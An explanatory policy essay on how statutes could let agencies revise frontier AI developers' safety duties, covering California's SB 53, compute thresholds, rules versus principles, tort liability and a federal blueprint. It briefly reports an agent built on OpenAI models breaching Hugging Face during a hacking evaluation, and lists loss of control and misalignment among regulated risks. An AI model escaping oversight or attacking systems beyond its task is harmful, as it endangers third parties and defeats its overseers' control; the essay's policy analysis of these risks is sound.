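# Letting an agency update the legal safety duties of frontier AI developers

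## What does it mean for an agency to update an AI developer's safety duties?

Frontier AI regulation places legal safety duties on the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A legislature can spell out each duty in a statute, which only the legislature can then change. Or it can state the aims and give an agency, a government body with specialist staff, the power to fill in the details and revise them later. Lawyers call this grant of power delegation. An agency updates a developer's duties when it uses the power to replace one requirement with another, usually because the models have changed or people have learned more about how to make them safe.

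Both happen often in this field. Anderljung, Schuett and Trager argued in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 summary of a longer white paper, that nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. Researchers keep finding new abilities in finished models when they train them a little further, give them tools or word their requests differently. The three authors therefore expected safety standards to change substantially over time, and listed as an open problem how to avoid locking in standards that turn out not to work.

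### Which companies, and which risks

Most of these laws define a frontier developer as a company that has used more than a set amount of computation to train a model. The usual reference point in the United States is California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025. It sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, counting both the original training run and later modifications of the model (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most of its duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest obligations from 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and foreign laws by the think tank CSIS. The AI company Anthropic has proposed covering developers of very large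 models that have more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026).

The word "frontier" is ambiguous in a way that matters for updating. Toner and Fist, who summarized a series of expert workshops in 2023, pointed out that it can mean the models at the cutting edge, a group that changes as the field advances, or any model above a certain level of risk, a group that only grows. If a statute sets the threshold at a fixed number of training operations, it covers only cutting-edge models at first. Within a few years those models become ordinary but are still covered, so the threshold moves closer to the second meaning. Whether that is a fault depends on whether the older models are still dangerous.

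The duties cover a narrow set of severe dangers. SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a listed kind. In such an incident, the model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes the control of its developer or user, or acts with no meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or commit what would be a serious crime, such as murder or theft, if a person did it. CSIS found that current American state bills use much the same list. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document that details how companies can meet the AI Act, adds large-scale manipulation and risks to fundamental rights.

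Developers and outside testers check whether a model poses such a risk by running evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. For cyber risk, testers might give the model a copy of a company network to attack and record whether it finds a way in, how far it gets and how much help it needs.

### The layers of law

Requirements on a developer can sit in five layers, which run roughly from the slowest to change to the quickest.

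| Layer | Who writes it | Does it bind the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | The legislature | Yes |
| Regulation | An agency, under a power that a statute gives it | Yes |
| Guidance | An agency | Not by itself |
| Technical standard | A standards body, public or private | Only if a law or regulation makes it binding |
| Safety framework | The developer | Only if a law or regulation requires the developer to follow it |

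An agency adopts a regulation through rulemaking, which in the United States usually means publishing a proposal, taking written comments from the public and then publishing a final rule. Guidance is the agency's published advice on how to comply, and issuing it normally takes far less procedure. A technical standard specifies a method or a level of performance in detail. A safety framework is the developer's own document on how it tests for severe risks and what it does when a model reaches set levels of capability. These can be ranked by speed only approximately, since a standards committee that works by consensus can take longer than an agency writing a rule.

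Consider how one duty would look in each layer: test the model for dangerous cyber capability before release.

A statute would state the duty in a sentence or two. California's SB 53 imposes it indirectly. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, which the law defines to include unsupervised cyberattacks. The developer must also publish a summary of its assessments by the time it deploys the model. SB 53 doesn't specify a test or a passing score, and the California legislature would have to amend the law to add either.

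A regulation would turn "assess" into minimum requirements for which kinds of attack to test for, how much access testers need, and when a modified model needs testing again. The American AI Security Act, a House bill of November 2026, would direct the Commerce Department to write such regulations with the Defense Department and the National Security Agency (NSA). Developers would have to give their models to the NSA before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the bill itself sets the length of the NSA's review at 30 days, with a possible extension of 30 more. If the NSA came to need 90 days for a thorough test, Commerce could not allow that by rewriting its own rules, because the limit would be in the statute.

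Guidance would describe one acceptable way to satisfy the regulation, perhaps a named set of hacking exercises. A developer could skip those exercises and still comply by showing that its own tests met the regulation. The agency could replace the exercises as soon as they became easy for models. Nothing quite like this exists yet at the federal level, because there is no federal duty for guidance to explain. The existing federal arrangements are voluntary. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 directed agencies to design a framework under which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, and it expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. According to CSIS, the Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also has agreements with five developers to evaluate models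 before their public release.

The technical standard would specify details such as how to build the test network, which tools the model gets, how many attempts it may make, and how to score a partial success. Senator Maria Cantwell's policy framework of October 2026 would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, develop standards for AI systems capable of catastrophic harm, including AI-enabled cyberattacks. Auditors would then verify that developers meet the federal safeguards before release, as MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* describes. NIST could revise the test method, but whether the revision bound anyone would depend on the law or regulation that cited the standard. Lawyers call this kind of citation incorporation by reference.

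At the bottom, the company's safety framework would name the level of cyber capability at which the company adds safeguards or holds a model back, and would say who runs the tests. The company can rewrite this document when it likes, but SB 53 requires it to review the framework at least once a year and to publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. A developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The framework is therefore binding, but the company decides what is in it. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* objects to this arrangement. The group, which campaigns for standards set by government, says that each of the three leading developers walked back or worked around its own safety commitments over the past two years, with no outside standard to stop it.

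A law can make a document binding even if the document is called guidance. California's SB 53 allows this for incident reporting. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal guidance document whose requirements are at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. A developer can then choose to meet its state reporting duties by following that document. A developer that makes this choice violates California law if it fails to meet the guidance, even though the guidance is not binding under federal law.

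### What an agency might change

An agency with the power to update these duties might change which developers the law covers, what they must do, or how someone checks that they have done it. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has separate provisions for each, but one of the bill's sponsors is now rewriting it.

Coverage depends largely on numerical thresholds, and small changes to them have large effects. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI, which estimates how much computation goes into well-known models, listed three models above 10^26 operations and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26, according to CSIS. Lowering California's threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would have raised the number of listed models above it from three to about eighteen. An agency may need to move the threshold for other reasons too. Toner and Fist warned that new training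 methods may need less computation, and that strict duties would tempt developers to count it creatively. They compared such counting to American bank customers splitting large transactions to stay under the $10,000 at which banks must report them.

When the agency updates developers' duties, it might require them to test for a new kind of attack or to protect a model's weights more strongly. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and a thief would need them to copy the model. The agency might also stop requiring a safeguard that attackers have learned to get around.

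Changing how compliance is tested can alter the burden on developers as much as changing the duty itself. Suppose a regulation forbids releasing any model that can break into a defended network unless extra safeguards are in place. A test that allows the model ten attempts will clear some models that would succeed at least once in a thousand. An agency that raised the number of attempts from ten to a thousand would tighten the regulation considerably without changing the duty's wording. Deciding whether the developer, a private assessor or a government laboratory checks compliance can have the same effect.

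### Binding revision and advice to the legislature

Some provisions let an agency recommend updates but not make them. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must review each year whether the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer still fit the technology. It reports its recommendations to the legislature, with the first report due by January 1, 2027. The definitions change only if the legislature amends them, and the review does not cover developers' duties.

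The European AI Office can designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk, and that designation alone subjects its developer to the strictest obligations. CSIS contrasts this with an abandoned draft of California's SB 53, under which the state's attorney general would have reported on dangerous smaller developers, but only the legislature could have brought them under the law. CSIS called that route potentially much longer, "albeit more democratic".

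The two kinds of provision differ in whether the agency's decision can change what a developer must do without further action by the legislature. If it cannot, the agency is an adviser, no matter how often the statute requires it to report.

### What "best practice" means

Legislators who want duties to keep up with the field often refer to "best practice", which can mean what leading developers already do, what independent experts recommend, or what evidence shows to work. SB 53 is closest to the first meaning, because it requires developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", along with national and international standards.

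The different meanings of "update" can lead to different requirements for testing cyber capability before release. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 index of AI companies, which CSIS cites, found that only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. An agency that copied common practice that year would have required little testing.

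Many independent experts want more, above all the involvement of outsiders. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired the working group on technical risk mitigation for the EU's Code of Practice, insists that companies should not assess their own work. Anderljung and colleagues also include outside scrutiny in their minimum standards. Industry has resisted making such scrutiny compulsory. Drafts of the California and New York laws required third-party evaluation, but the enacted versions do not. Illinois kept its requirement.

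Safety testing can itself cause harm, and bringing in outside testers would not be enough to prevent it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the breach began during an internal evaluation that prompts models to attempt advanced hacking, and it involved a model that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI was testing before release, as experts and legislators ask, and the test caused the harm. An independent evaluator using an equally insecure environment could have had the same accident. The incident suggests that testers should also secure the test environment before giving a capable model hacking tasks. One failure can show that a precaution fell short, but it would take a longer record to establish which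 security measures are good enough.

Several federal proposals in late 2026 would give the Commerce Department a role in setting and revising developers' duties. But Crowell & Moring expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

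## What is gained and what is lost by fixing the duties in the statute?

When a duty is fixed in the statute, developers know exactly what they must do, and only the legislature can remove the duty. But the duty stays the same when the facts behind it change. Any design that avoids this problem gives up some certainty or some legislative control.

For the duty to test a model for dangerous cyber capability before release, a legislature could write detailed rules that name the exercises, the number of attempts and the score at which the developer must hold the model back. It could enact only a broad principle, such as that developers must keep the risk of AI-enabled cyberattacks to an acceptable level, and leave each developer to work out how. It could enact the principle and have an agency turn it into rules as testing improves. Or it could rely on the general duty of reasonable care, under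 which a court decides after an attack whether the developer was careful enough.

| Design | Certainty | Enforceability | Speed of correction | Democratic control | Resistance to weakening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed rules in the statute | High | Easy to check | Slow, because it takes a new law | Legislators vote on the details | Strong against pressure on an agency, weak against technical change |
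| Broad principles in the statute | Low | Hard without an expert regulator | Fast, because practice can change while the law stays the same | Legislators vote on the aims only | Weak if developers decide what the principle requires |
| Principles that an agency turns into rules | Low at first, then higher | Improves as rules arrive | Usually months to years for each rule | Legislators set the aims and can overrule the agency | Depends on the agency and on the limits in the statute |
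| Reasonable care, applied by courts | Low until courts have decided similar cases | Each injured party must sue and prove its case | Continuous, but only through lawsuits | Judges and juries decide unless legislators step in | No single body to lobby, but the standard can sink with industry practice |

Rules provide certainty by being precise. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares a motorway speed limit with an instruction to drive at a reasonable speed. If the limit is 70 miles per hour, drivers and police can both tell in advance that 65 complies. Nobody can be as sure what counts as reasonable, and an official has to judge each case. But whoever sets the limit has to know which speed is safe. A legislature can require a reasonable speed without knowing that, because drivers are left to work it out.

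Detailed rules and broad principles can both produce bad compliance. Companies may follow a detailed rule mechanically or exploit its gaps, as Volkswagen did when it sold diesel cars that cut their emissions only under test conditions. Companies interpret a principle for themselves, so cautious ones may do more than necessary and bold ones too little.

Statutes are also harder to attack in court. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, argues that the effort of passing a statute gives it democratic legitimacy and legal resilience. Several arguments that might persuade a judge to strike down an agency's definition would not work against one the legislature wrote. The same effort makes a statute slow to correct. An agency can usually revise a regulation faster, though that can still take several months to several years.

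It is less obvious which design best resists weakening. An agency cannot relax a duty fixed in the statute, but the duty can still weaken without any vote or lobbying if developers become able to build an equally dangerous model that its terms don't cover. This is the main worry about the compute threshold.

### How a compute threshold ages

The figure of 10^26 operations entered American policy through President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked. The order used it as a placeholder to identify which models developers had to report until the Commerce Department wrote a technical definition. *Legal Considerations* explains that the order used this figure partly because the most capable models at the time had been trained with 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer, so a model trained with 10^26 would be a significant step into unknown territory. The figure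 reflected how much computation developers had already used, rather than a measured point at which models become dangerous.

A count of training operations is useful in a law because developers can estimate it before training starts and others can verify it. Capabilities are much harder to measure, and nobody can measure them until the model exists. The disadvantage is that legislators care about risk, and the count is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk.

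Better algorithms weaken the link between computation and capability. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the lowest estimate, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today would need 10^25 in about two years. At the highest, the same drop would take less than seven months. That range is too wide for a legislature to sensibly write a schedule of threshold reductions into the statute. Lowering the threshold would not work forever, either. If someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer graphics chip, governments probably could not use computation to decide whom to regulate at all.

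Developers can also get more from a model after training by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts at a task. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 training operations when the model answers in a single pass may require only 10^24 when it samples repeatedly or reasons at length. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but a gap of that size would put the model far below both the Californian and the European thresholds. All the threshold regimes the paper reviews count training computation, and none attaches a duty to inference, the computation used to run a model.

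Developers can also stay under the compute threshold in other ways. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model to imitate a stronger one, and fine-tuning, which typically needs less than 1% of the original training computation. California's SB 53 counts the computation used for later modifications toward a model's total, but an addition of under 1% will rarely push a model over the threshold, even if it changes what the model can do.

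Legislators could try to repair the measure. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a score that combines the two kinds of computation on a logarithmic scale:

score = a × log(training computation) + b × log(inference computation)

The letters a and b are weights. With equal weights, a model trained with 10^24 operations gets the same score as one trained with 10^26 if the first uses a hundred times as much inference. The paper calls the formula imperfect as an estimate of capability. It would also be awkward as a legal test, because the amount of inference varies from task to task and users often choose it after release, so a developer could not be sure before training whether the law would apply.

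Winter and Bullock's *The Governance Misspecification Problem* gives a general account of what is going wrong here. Laws often regulate a proxy, something easy to identify, in place of what legislators care about. The paper uses H.L.A. Hart's example of a rule against vehicles in a park. The rule is overinclusive if its purpose is to spare visitors diesel fumes, because it also bans vehicles that emit none. It is underinclusive if its purpose is to prevent loud music, because anyone can carry in a loudspeaker. Some mismatch is worth accepting. A speed limit of 55 is easier to follow and enforce than "drive safely", though some driving above 55 is safe and some below it is dangerous. A rule is misspecified when the proxy serves the purpose so badly that the rule becomes ineffective or does harm.

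A compute threshold can become overinclusive and underinclusive at the same time. As computing gets cheaper, more developers cross the threshold with ordinary models, and as algorithms improve, developers can train more capable models without reaching it. Winter and Bullock note that the cost of training a basic model to classify images with 93% accuracy fell from $1,000 to $5 between 2017 and 2021. A threshold of 10^26 operations seems only mildly overinclusive so far, because Epoch AI's list shows so few models above it. The list does not show how many dangerous models fall below the threshold, so it cannot establish whether the threshold is underinclusive.

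California's legislators tried to guard against each failure in turn. In May 2024 the state senate passed a version of SB 1047, a frontier AI bill that Governor Newsom later vetoed. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with that much computation in 2024. The final version dropped the second test, which would have covered efficient models. It covered a newly trained model only if training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. A state agency could have changed the number of operations from 2027, but the bill fixed the $100 million. If efficient training had brought the cost of dangerous models below that amount, the agency could not have covered them by lowering the number of operations.

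Courts cannot always fix a statutory term that no longer works. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which required makers of digital recording equipment to pay royalties, was obsolete in less than six years. Congress had expected digital tape recorders to become common, and the act's definitions left out recordings stored on computer hard drives. When the record industry sued the maker of an early MP3 player, a federal appeals court acknowledged that its ruling would gut the act, but held that the plain wording did not cover the device.

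Letting an agency change a number does not fix a rule if the number measures the wrong thing. In 1991 the American government restricted exports of "supercomputers", which it defined as machines capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. The Clinton administration raised the limit to 1,500 million in 1994, 7,000 million in 1996 and 12,300 million in 1999, and then three more times in 2000, to 85,000 million. By the late 1990s, however, buyers could link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers. No limit on single machines could then control access to that much computing power, yet the government kept the measure until 2006. Winter and Bullock count nearly seven years in which the controls were badly misspecified. They chose their cases to show how rules fail, so the cases are not evidence of how often rules fail.

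Some critics would give up fixed thresholds altogether. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who calls them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Schuett and colleagues would keep the threshold, but only as a first filter to determine which developers must carry out an extensive risk assessment. The result would then determine what else the developer must do. This limits the harm when the filter catches a safe model but doesn't help when it misses a dangerous one.

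### Starting with principles and moving to rules

Schuett and colleagues recommend that legislators begin mostly with principles, such as a requirement to reduce the risks from frontier models to an acceptable level. Regulators and independent third parties would closely watch how each developer complied. As good practice emerged and regulators gained expertise, the requirements would become more specific.

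The oversight is as important as the principles. Before deployment, a developer might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough. Regulators would have powers to investigate and to correct practices that fell short, and some might work permanently in developers' offices. The argument is that it is easier to judge whether a developer's precautions are adequate than to specify them in advance, so an agency can start overseeing companies before it knows enough to write detailed rules.

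The right amount of detail differs from duty to duty. To judge it, Schuett and colleagues ask how well people understand the risk, whether a known precaution would reduce it, how much legal certainty matters, and how closely companies' interests match the public's. They would already make reporting duties quite specific, because governments know roughly what information to ask for and companies have commercial reasons to withhold it. They put security somewhere in the middle, because the details are complex and the threats to AI systems are still unclear, but national security agencies have long experience of protecting secrets from foreign states.

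They would keep the duty to test for dangerous capabilities abstract, even in technical standards. The result of such a test depends heavily on elicitation, which means using better instructions, tools or extra training to draw out what a model can do. The best methods vary between models, and a developer's own staff usually know the most about its models.

Regulation can also move from rules to principles. American nuclear regulators began with detailed requirements and moved toward principles from the 1990s. By then the requirements had clearly failed to prevent major accidents such as the one at Three Mile Island, and many considered them too burdensome. Schuett and colleagues point out that, unlike in AI, the regulators started out with more relevant expertise than the industry, because the US military had developed nuclear technology first. That expertise allowed them to write detailed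 rules early.

The chapter also says that rules would be the better starting point only if adequate safety measures existed that legislators could describe, people outside the companies were about as good as those inside at inventing new ones, and legal certainty was a main aim of the policy. It concludes that these conditions did not hold for most duties in 2024.

### Do the conditions still favour principles?

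The risks still surprise developers. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face began in one of OpenAI's own evaluations. A statute written a year earlier could easily have required hacking tests without requiring the developer to contain them.

Safety practice has matured unevenly since 2024, and written frameworks have advanced furthest. Dean Ball's draft *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (2025) opposes prescriptive regulation of AI development while the technology is young, but it lists a dozen things that a safety framework must describe, including its capability thresholds, its protection of model weights and its reporting lines to senior management. A legislature can write such a list too, since a sceptic of regulation has already done so.

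The tests themselves are less settled, and most companies in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 index did not report substantive tests for the most serious dangers. Tests also become less useful as developers optimize for them. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, treats this as a general feature of measurement. A legislature now has fair grounds for fixing what a framework must contain, but much weaker grounds for fixing a particular test or passing score.

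Schuett and colleagues assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest. ARI's complaint that developers have retreated from their own commitments supports this assumption, though ARI is a campaign group. Schuett and colleagues say the assumption does not settle the choice between principles and rules. It is a reason not to let companies interpret principles for themselves, but also a reason to expect them to game rules, so someone else has to check what they do under either approach.

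Government expertise has probably grown. CAISI's voluntary testing agreements with developers should give its staff practical experience. But the proposal calls for the power to correct poor practice, which these agreements do not give CAISI.

Companies big enough to fall under most of SB 53's duties can still cope with vague ones, because they can afford lawyers and auditors to work out what those require. Much smaller companies would find this harder if an agency extended the same duties to them.

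These conditions support specific rules for documents and reporting, and principles for testing and safeguards. They also make it risky to adopt only half of the proposal. SB 53, which has developers write their own frameworks, resembles the opening stage that Schuett and colleagues describe. But it gives no regulator the power to reject a poor framework, so it mainly punishes companies for breaking their own promises.

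*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) argues that most work on AI governance focuses on which rules to adopt, and that law must also build the institutions that produce and apply rules. One of its examples is a register of frontier models. A register would be useful whatever the duties were, because an agency cannot oversee developers it does not know about.

Schuett and colleagues would time the move to rules by how far good practice and regulators' abilities have developed, but someone still has to decide when both have developed enough. A developer that prefers vague duties will always have a reason to say it is too soon.

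### The case for a minimal federal law

In American debate, the main alternative to a strong agency is a short federal law that requires little of developers and limits what states can require. Ball's draft is a detailed example. A developer that had spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over the previous three years would have to publish a safety framework. The framework would have to include thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the developer would choose them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, would enforce the duty. For three years, states could not impose new duties on how developers build, test or release models in the areas of algorithmic pricing, discrimination, disclosure and mental health.

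Better algorithms could let a company stay under a compute threshold by training its models with less compute. Ball's spending trigger could still cover that company, because better algorithms do not change what it has already spent. But a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply would fall outside the law.

Supporters of a minimal law value predictability most. Ball's draft warns that a patchwork of state and local rules discourages innovation, fragments safety practices and makes it harder for startups to compete. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the White House's March 2026 legislative framework sought a "minimally burdensome national standard". The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) made a similar complaint that spring when it asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, which he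 signed.

This is a good argument against fifty different sets of duties, but a weaker one against letting a single federal agency update one set, because developers would still face only one rulebook at a time. They would be less sure that the rulebook will be the same in two years, but fixed wording does not guarantee that either. Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars defined them so broadly that it technically covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to repeal and replace it, as Winter and Bullock describe.

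In November 2025, CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that displacing state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from companies adopting AI faster. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, not on an independent estimate.

The figure also concerns state AI laws of every kind. Wagener counted 1,134 state bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. The figure is therefore weak evidence of what a few frontier developers would pay to follow safety duties that a federal agency revises. They would still face costs, since a revision can require new tests, new documents and more legal advice. A statute that never changes avoids those costs, but developers may keep paying to meet a requirement that no longer makes anyone safer.

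*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) disputes the idea that fast technical change calls for equally fast lawmaking. It argues that people have reflexively called for new statutes, rules and agencies in response to technologies from the printing press to generative AI. On this view, an agency that can revise developers' duties might act on a passing alarm without a vote in the legislature. When the White House published its framework, CCIA president Matt Schruers warned that "an overly restrictive approach not calibrated for risk may invite legal challenge."

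Schuett and colleagues agree with the supporters of a minimal law that the technology is too new for most detailed rules. Unlike those supporters, they think that a public body has to judge in the meantime whether developers' own choices are good enough.

One answer to distrust is to limit the agency's power, as Ball's draft does. It lists three subjects for FTC rules: how to measure monthly users, when a modified model needs fresh evaluation and safeguards, and what format disclosures should take. The rules would have to be "narrowly tailored". The FTC could also make voluntary Commerce Department guidance binding by citing it in a rule, and that guidance could cover evaluations, safeguards and security. So even a draft written to restrain regulators lets an agency make and revise some technical judgments.

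Even with a minimal statute, someone has to decide what counts as adequate safety. Under Ball's draft, the developer decides first, and a court decides again if someone is harmed and sues.

### How a duty of reasonable care updates itself

Ball's draft states that the tort tradition is better suited than static regulation or licensing to a fast-changing technology. Tort law lets people sue whoever wrongfully harmed them. In most accident cases, the question is whether the defendant took reasonable care, meaning the care a sensible person in the same position would have taken.

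Courts apply this duty afresh in each case, so it can become stricter without any action by a legislature or an agency. Suppose Hugging Face sued OpenAI over the July breach, claiming that OpenAI had run its hacking evaluation carelessly. The court would hear how other developers isolate such tests, since industry custom is evidence of what care is reasonable. Each side would call experts to testify about which precautions were available, what they cost and whether they would have prevented the breach. If most developers then adopted stronger isolation, the next defendant would face evidence of that stronger practice.

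Courts can require more care than is customary in an industry. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most of the industry had not adopted radios either, but the court said that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution. This matters for AI developers because safety testing has commonly been limited.

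Published safety frameworks would provide better evidence for such lawsuits. An injured party could compare the developer's framework with its competitors' frameworks and with what the developer actually did. Ball's draft would also have courts consider how the developer distributed the model and who had "material control". Material control means having both the technical ability and the legal authority to direct the system in the setting where the harm occurred. A company that runs a model on its own servers will usually have more control than one that releases the weights for download. The draft creates no presumption of liability in either case.

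This way of updating depends on lawsuits, and most lawsuits follow an injury. Courts can sometimes order a company to stop a dangerous activity before anyone is hurt, but they do not routinely inspect products before release. Fear of being sued can make developers careful in advance, and so can insurers who set conditions for cover. These pressures work best when accidents are common enough for courts to build up a body of decisions, and small enough that the companies responsible can pay for the damage.

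The catastrophic risks that frontier AI laws cover meet neither condition. Even the smallest disaster that meets SB 53's definition would do very serious damage, and the worst could do far more. Once the possible damage exceeds a company's total assets, further liability gives it little extra reason to take care. After a biological attack, the victims might also be unable to prove that a particular model had helped the attacker. Even a successful claim may end in a private settlement, which leaves other developers with no ruling to learn from.

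A legislature can combine reasonable care with the other designs. American courts often treat the breach of a safety statute or regulation as proof of negligence, or at least as evidence of it, but compliance usually does not rule negligence out. A regulation that required developers to isolate hacking tests in a certain way would therefore set a minimum. A court could still find that a careful developer would have done more once better methods were available, even if the agency had not yet revised the regulation. This would work only if Congress left state negligence law in place when it displaced state AI laws.

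## What must a statute say to give an agency this task?

Judges can start to demand more care from developers without new permission from the legislature. An agency has only the powers that a statute gives it, so the wording of the statute decides what it can change, when it must act and when it must stop. A short delegation in plain English might read:

1. At least once every 18 months, the agency shall review its minimum standards for how large frontier developers test for and control the listed risks. It shall then revise each standard or publish its reasons for keeping it.
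2. Each standard must be adequate to protect the public. In judging this, the agency shall consider developers' practice, government testing, independent research and the findings of its examiners.
3. The agency may add a risk to the list but may not remove one. It may not adopt a standard that gives the public less protection than the one it replaces.
4. The agency may order a developer to stop an activity that poses an imminent danger of severe harm. The order lapses after 72 hours unless the agency asks a court to extend it.
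5. This law expires after nine years unless Congress renews it.

Most of these provisions follow *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for a federal law that Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) released on August 10, 2026. The 18-month cycle does not come from the blueprint, which leaves the length open. The blueprint is a policy paper, and ARI says its view of any bill will depend on the statutory language.

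### What the agency may change

ARI would write five areas of risk into the statute:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats
- offensive cyber capability
- automated AI research and development
- harmful manipulation, including large influence operations
- autonomy, which includes misalignment and loss of control

For each area, a developer's safety framework would have to explain how the developer tests for the risk, why those tests are sufficient, which results make it respond, and when it notifies federal authorities. The regulator could add a sixth area if a new threat appeared.

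American law already lets agencies enlarge some categories that Congress has created. *Defining “Frontier AI”* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) cites the federal pesticide statute, which defines "pest" to include any organism that the head of the responsible agency declares to be one.

If the statute fixes the list of areas, the agency cannot remove one by any procedure. ARI says that regulators may never "summarily" remove one of the five, since each is in the statute. A legislator who copied "summarily" into the third paragraph of the model clause would create a loophole, because "may not summarily remove" suggests that the agency may remove a risk after a full rulemaking.

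The agency also needs the power to change which developers the law covers. ARI would cover a developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. The regulator would have to review the compute threshold at fixed intervals and adjust it as compute becomes a less reliable measure of capability. It should eventually adopt a workable definition based on capabilities.

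ARI gives no similar instruction for the $100 million threshold, so it would apparently stay fixed until Congress amended it, like the cost threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047. A fixed threshold matters less in ARI's version because it counts everything a developer spends on training in a year rather than the cost of a single model.

### "May", "shall" and the review cycle

The first paragraph of the model clause says that the agency "shall" review its standards, which creates a duty. If it said "may", an agency that never reviewed them would break no law. In the United States, people harmed by an agency's inaction can sometimes get a court to order it to do what a statute clearly requires.

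The statute's wording of what the agency "shall" do also matters. If the agency had only to review its standards, it could publish a report every 18 months and change nothing, while a duty to revise them would force it to alter standards that still worked. The model clause requires the agency either to revise the standards or to publish its reasons for not doing so, which leaves the choice with the agency but makes it harder to leave the standards unchanged without explanation.

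Congress can also push an agency toward a particular answer. Van Arsdale and Frazier describe a consumer safety law that effectively turned a private body's toy standards into federal ones and required the Consumer Product Safety Commission to add future revisions to its rules. A clause like that gives much of the practical power to whoever writes the private standard.

A statute that requires an agency to review safety duties must also say how often. Senator Cantwell's framework would have federal AI standards "regularly updated", according to Crowell & Moring's *Proposed AI Governance Framework* (2026). An agency that updated them once a decade could claim to comply. ARI insists on a fixed cycle, which is stricter in principle, but it doesn't specify the length, so a developer or a court would have no deadline to hold the agency to.

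The missing cycle length matters more because ARI's whole scheme would expire after nine years. ARI would have the regulator start updating the minimum standards after an initial round in which developers file their frameworks. If that round took one full cycle, an 18-month cycle would leave time for five updates before the law expired, and a three-year cycle would leave time for two.

### How strict a standard may be

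Suppose most large developers' safeguards block 80% of attempts to misuse their models for hacking, the best demonstrated safeguard blocks 95%, and the agency concludes that the public needs 99%. (These figures are invented.) If the statute tells the agency to follow common industry practice, the agency can require about 80%. If the statute says a standard must be feasible, and courts take that to mean that someone has already achieved it, the agency can require up to 95%. The agency can require 99% only if the statute tells it to set a standard that adequately protects the public.

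ARI chose adequacy, so the regulator would use its own judgment instead of averaging what companies do or defaulting to industry's best practices. ARI adds that "proven feasibility informs the floor [the minimum standard] but does not cap it". The regulator can require more of every developer in a later cycle once one developer demonstrates a stronger safeguard, and it can still ask for more than companies now do if nobody has demonstrated one.

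The argument for leaving out a cap is that developers hold most of the evidence about what is feasible. If the agency could require only what someone had already achieved, companies could keep the standard low by investing little in better safeguards or by keeping them secret. ARI wants only the regulator to be able to set the minimum standard.

A standard that no company can meet works as a ban, at least until someone invents the missing safeguard. ARI accepts something close to that. When people dispute whether a safeguard is adequate, ARI would have the developer halt further development or deployment until they resolve the dispute. It does not say who may raise such a dispute or how long the halt may last, and a statute would need to settle both.

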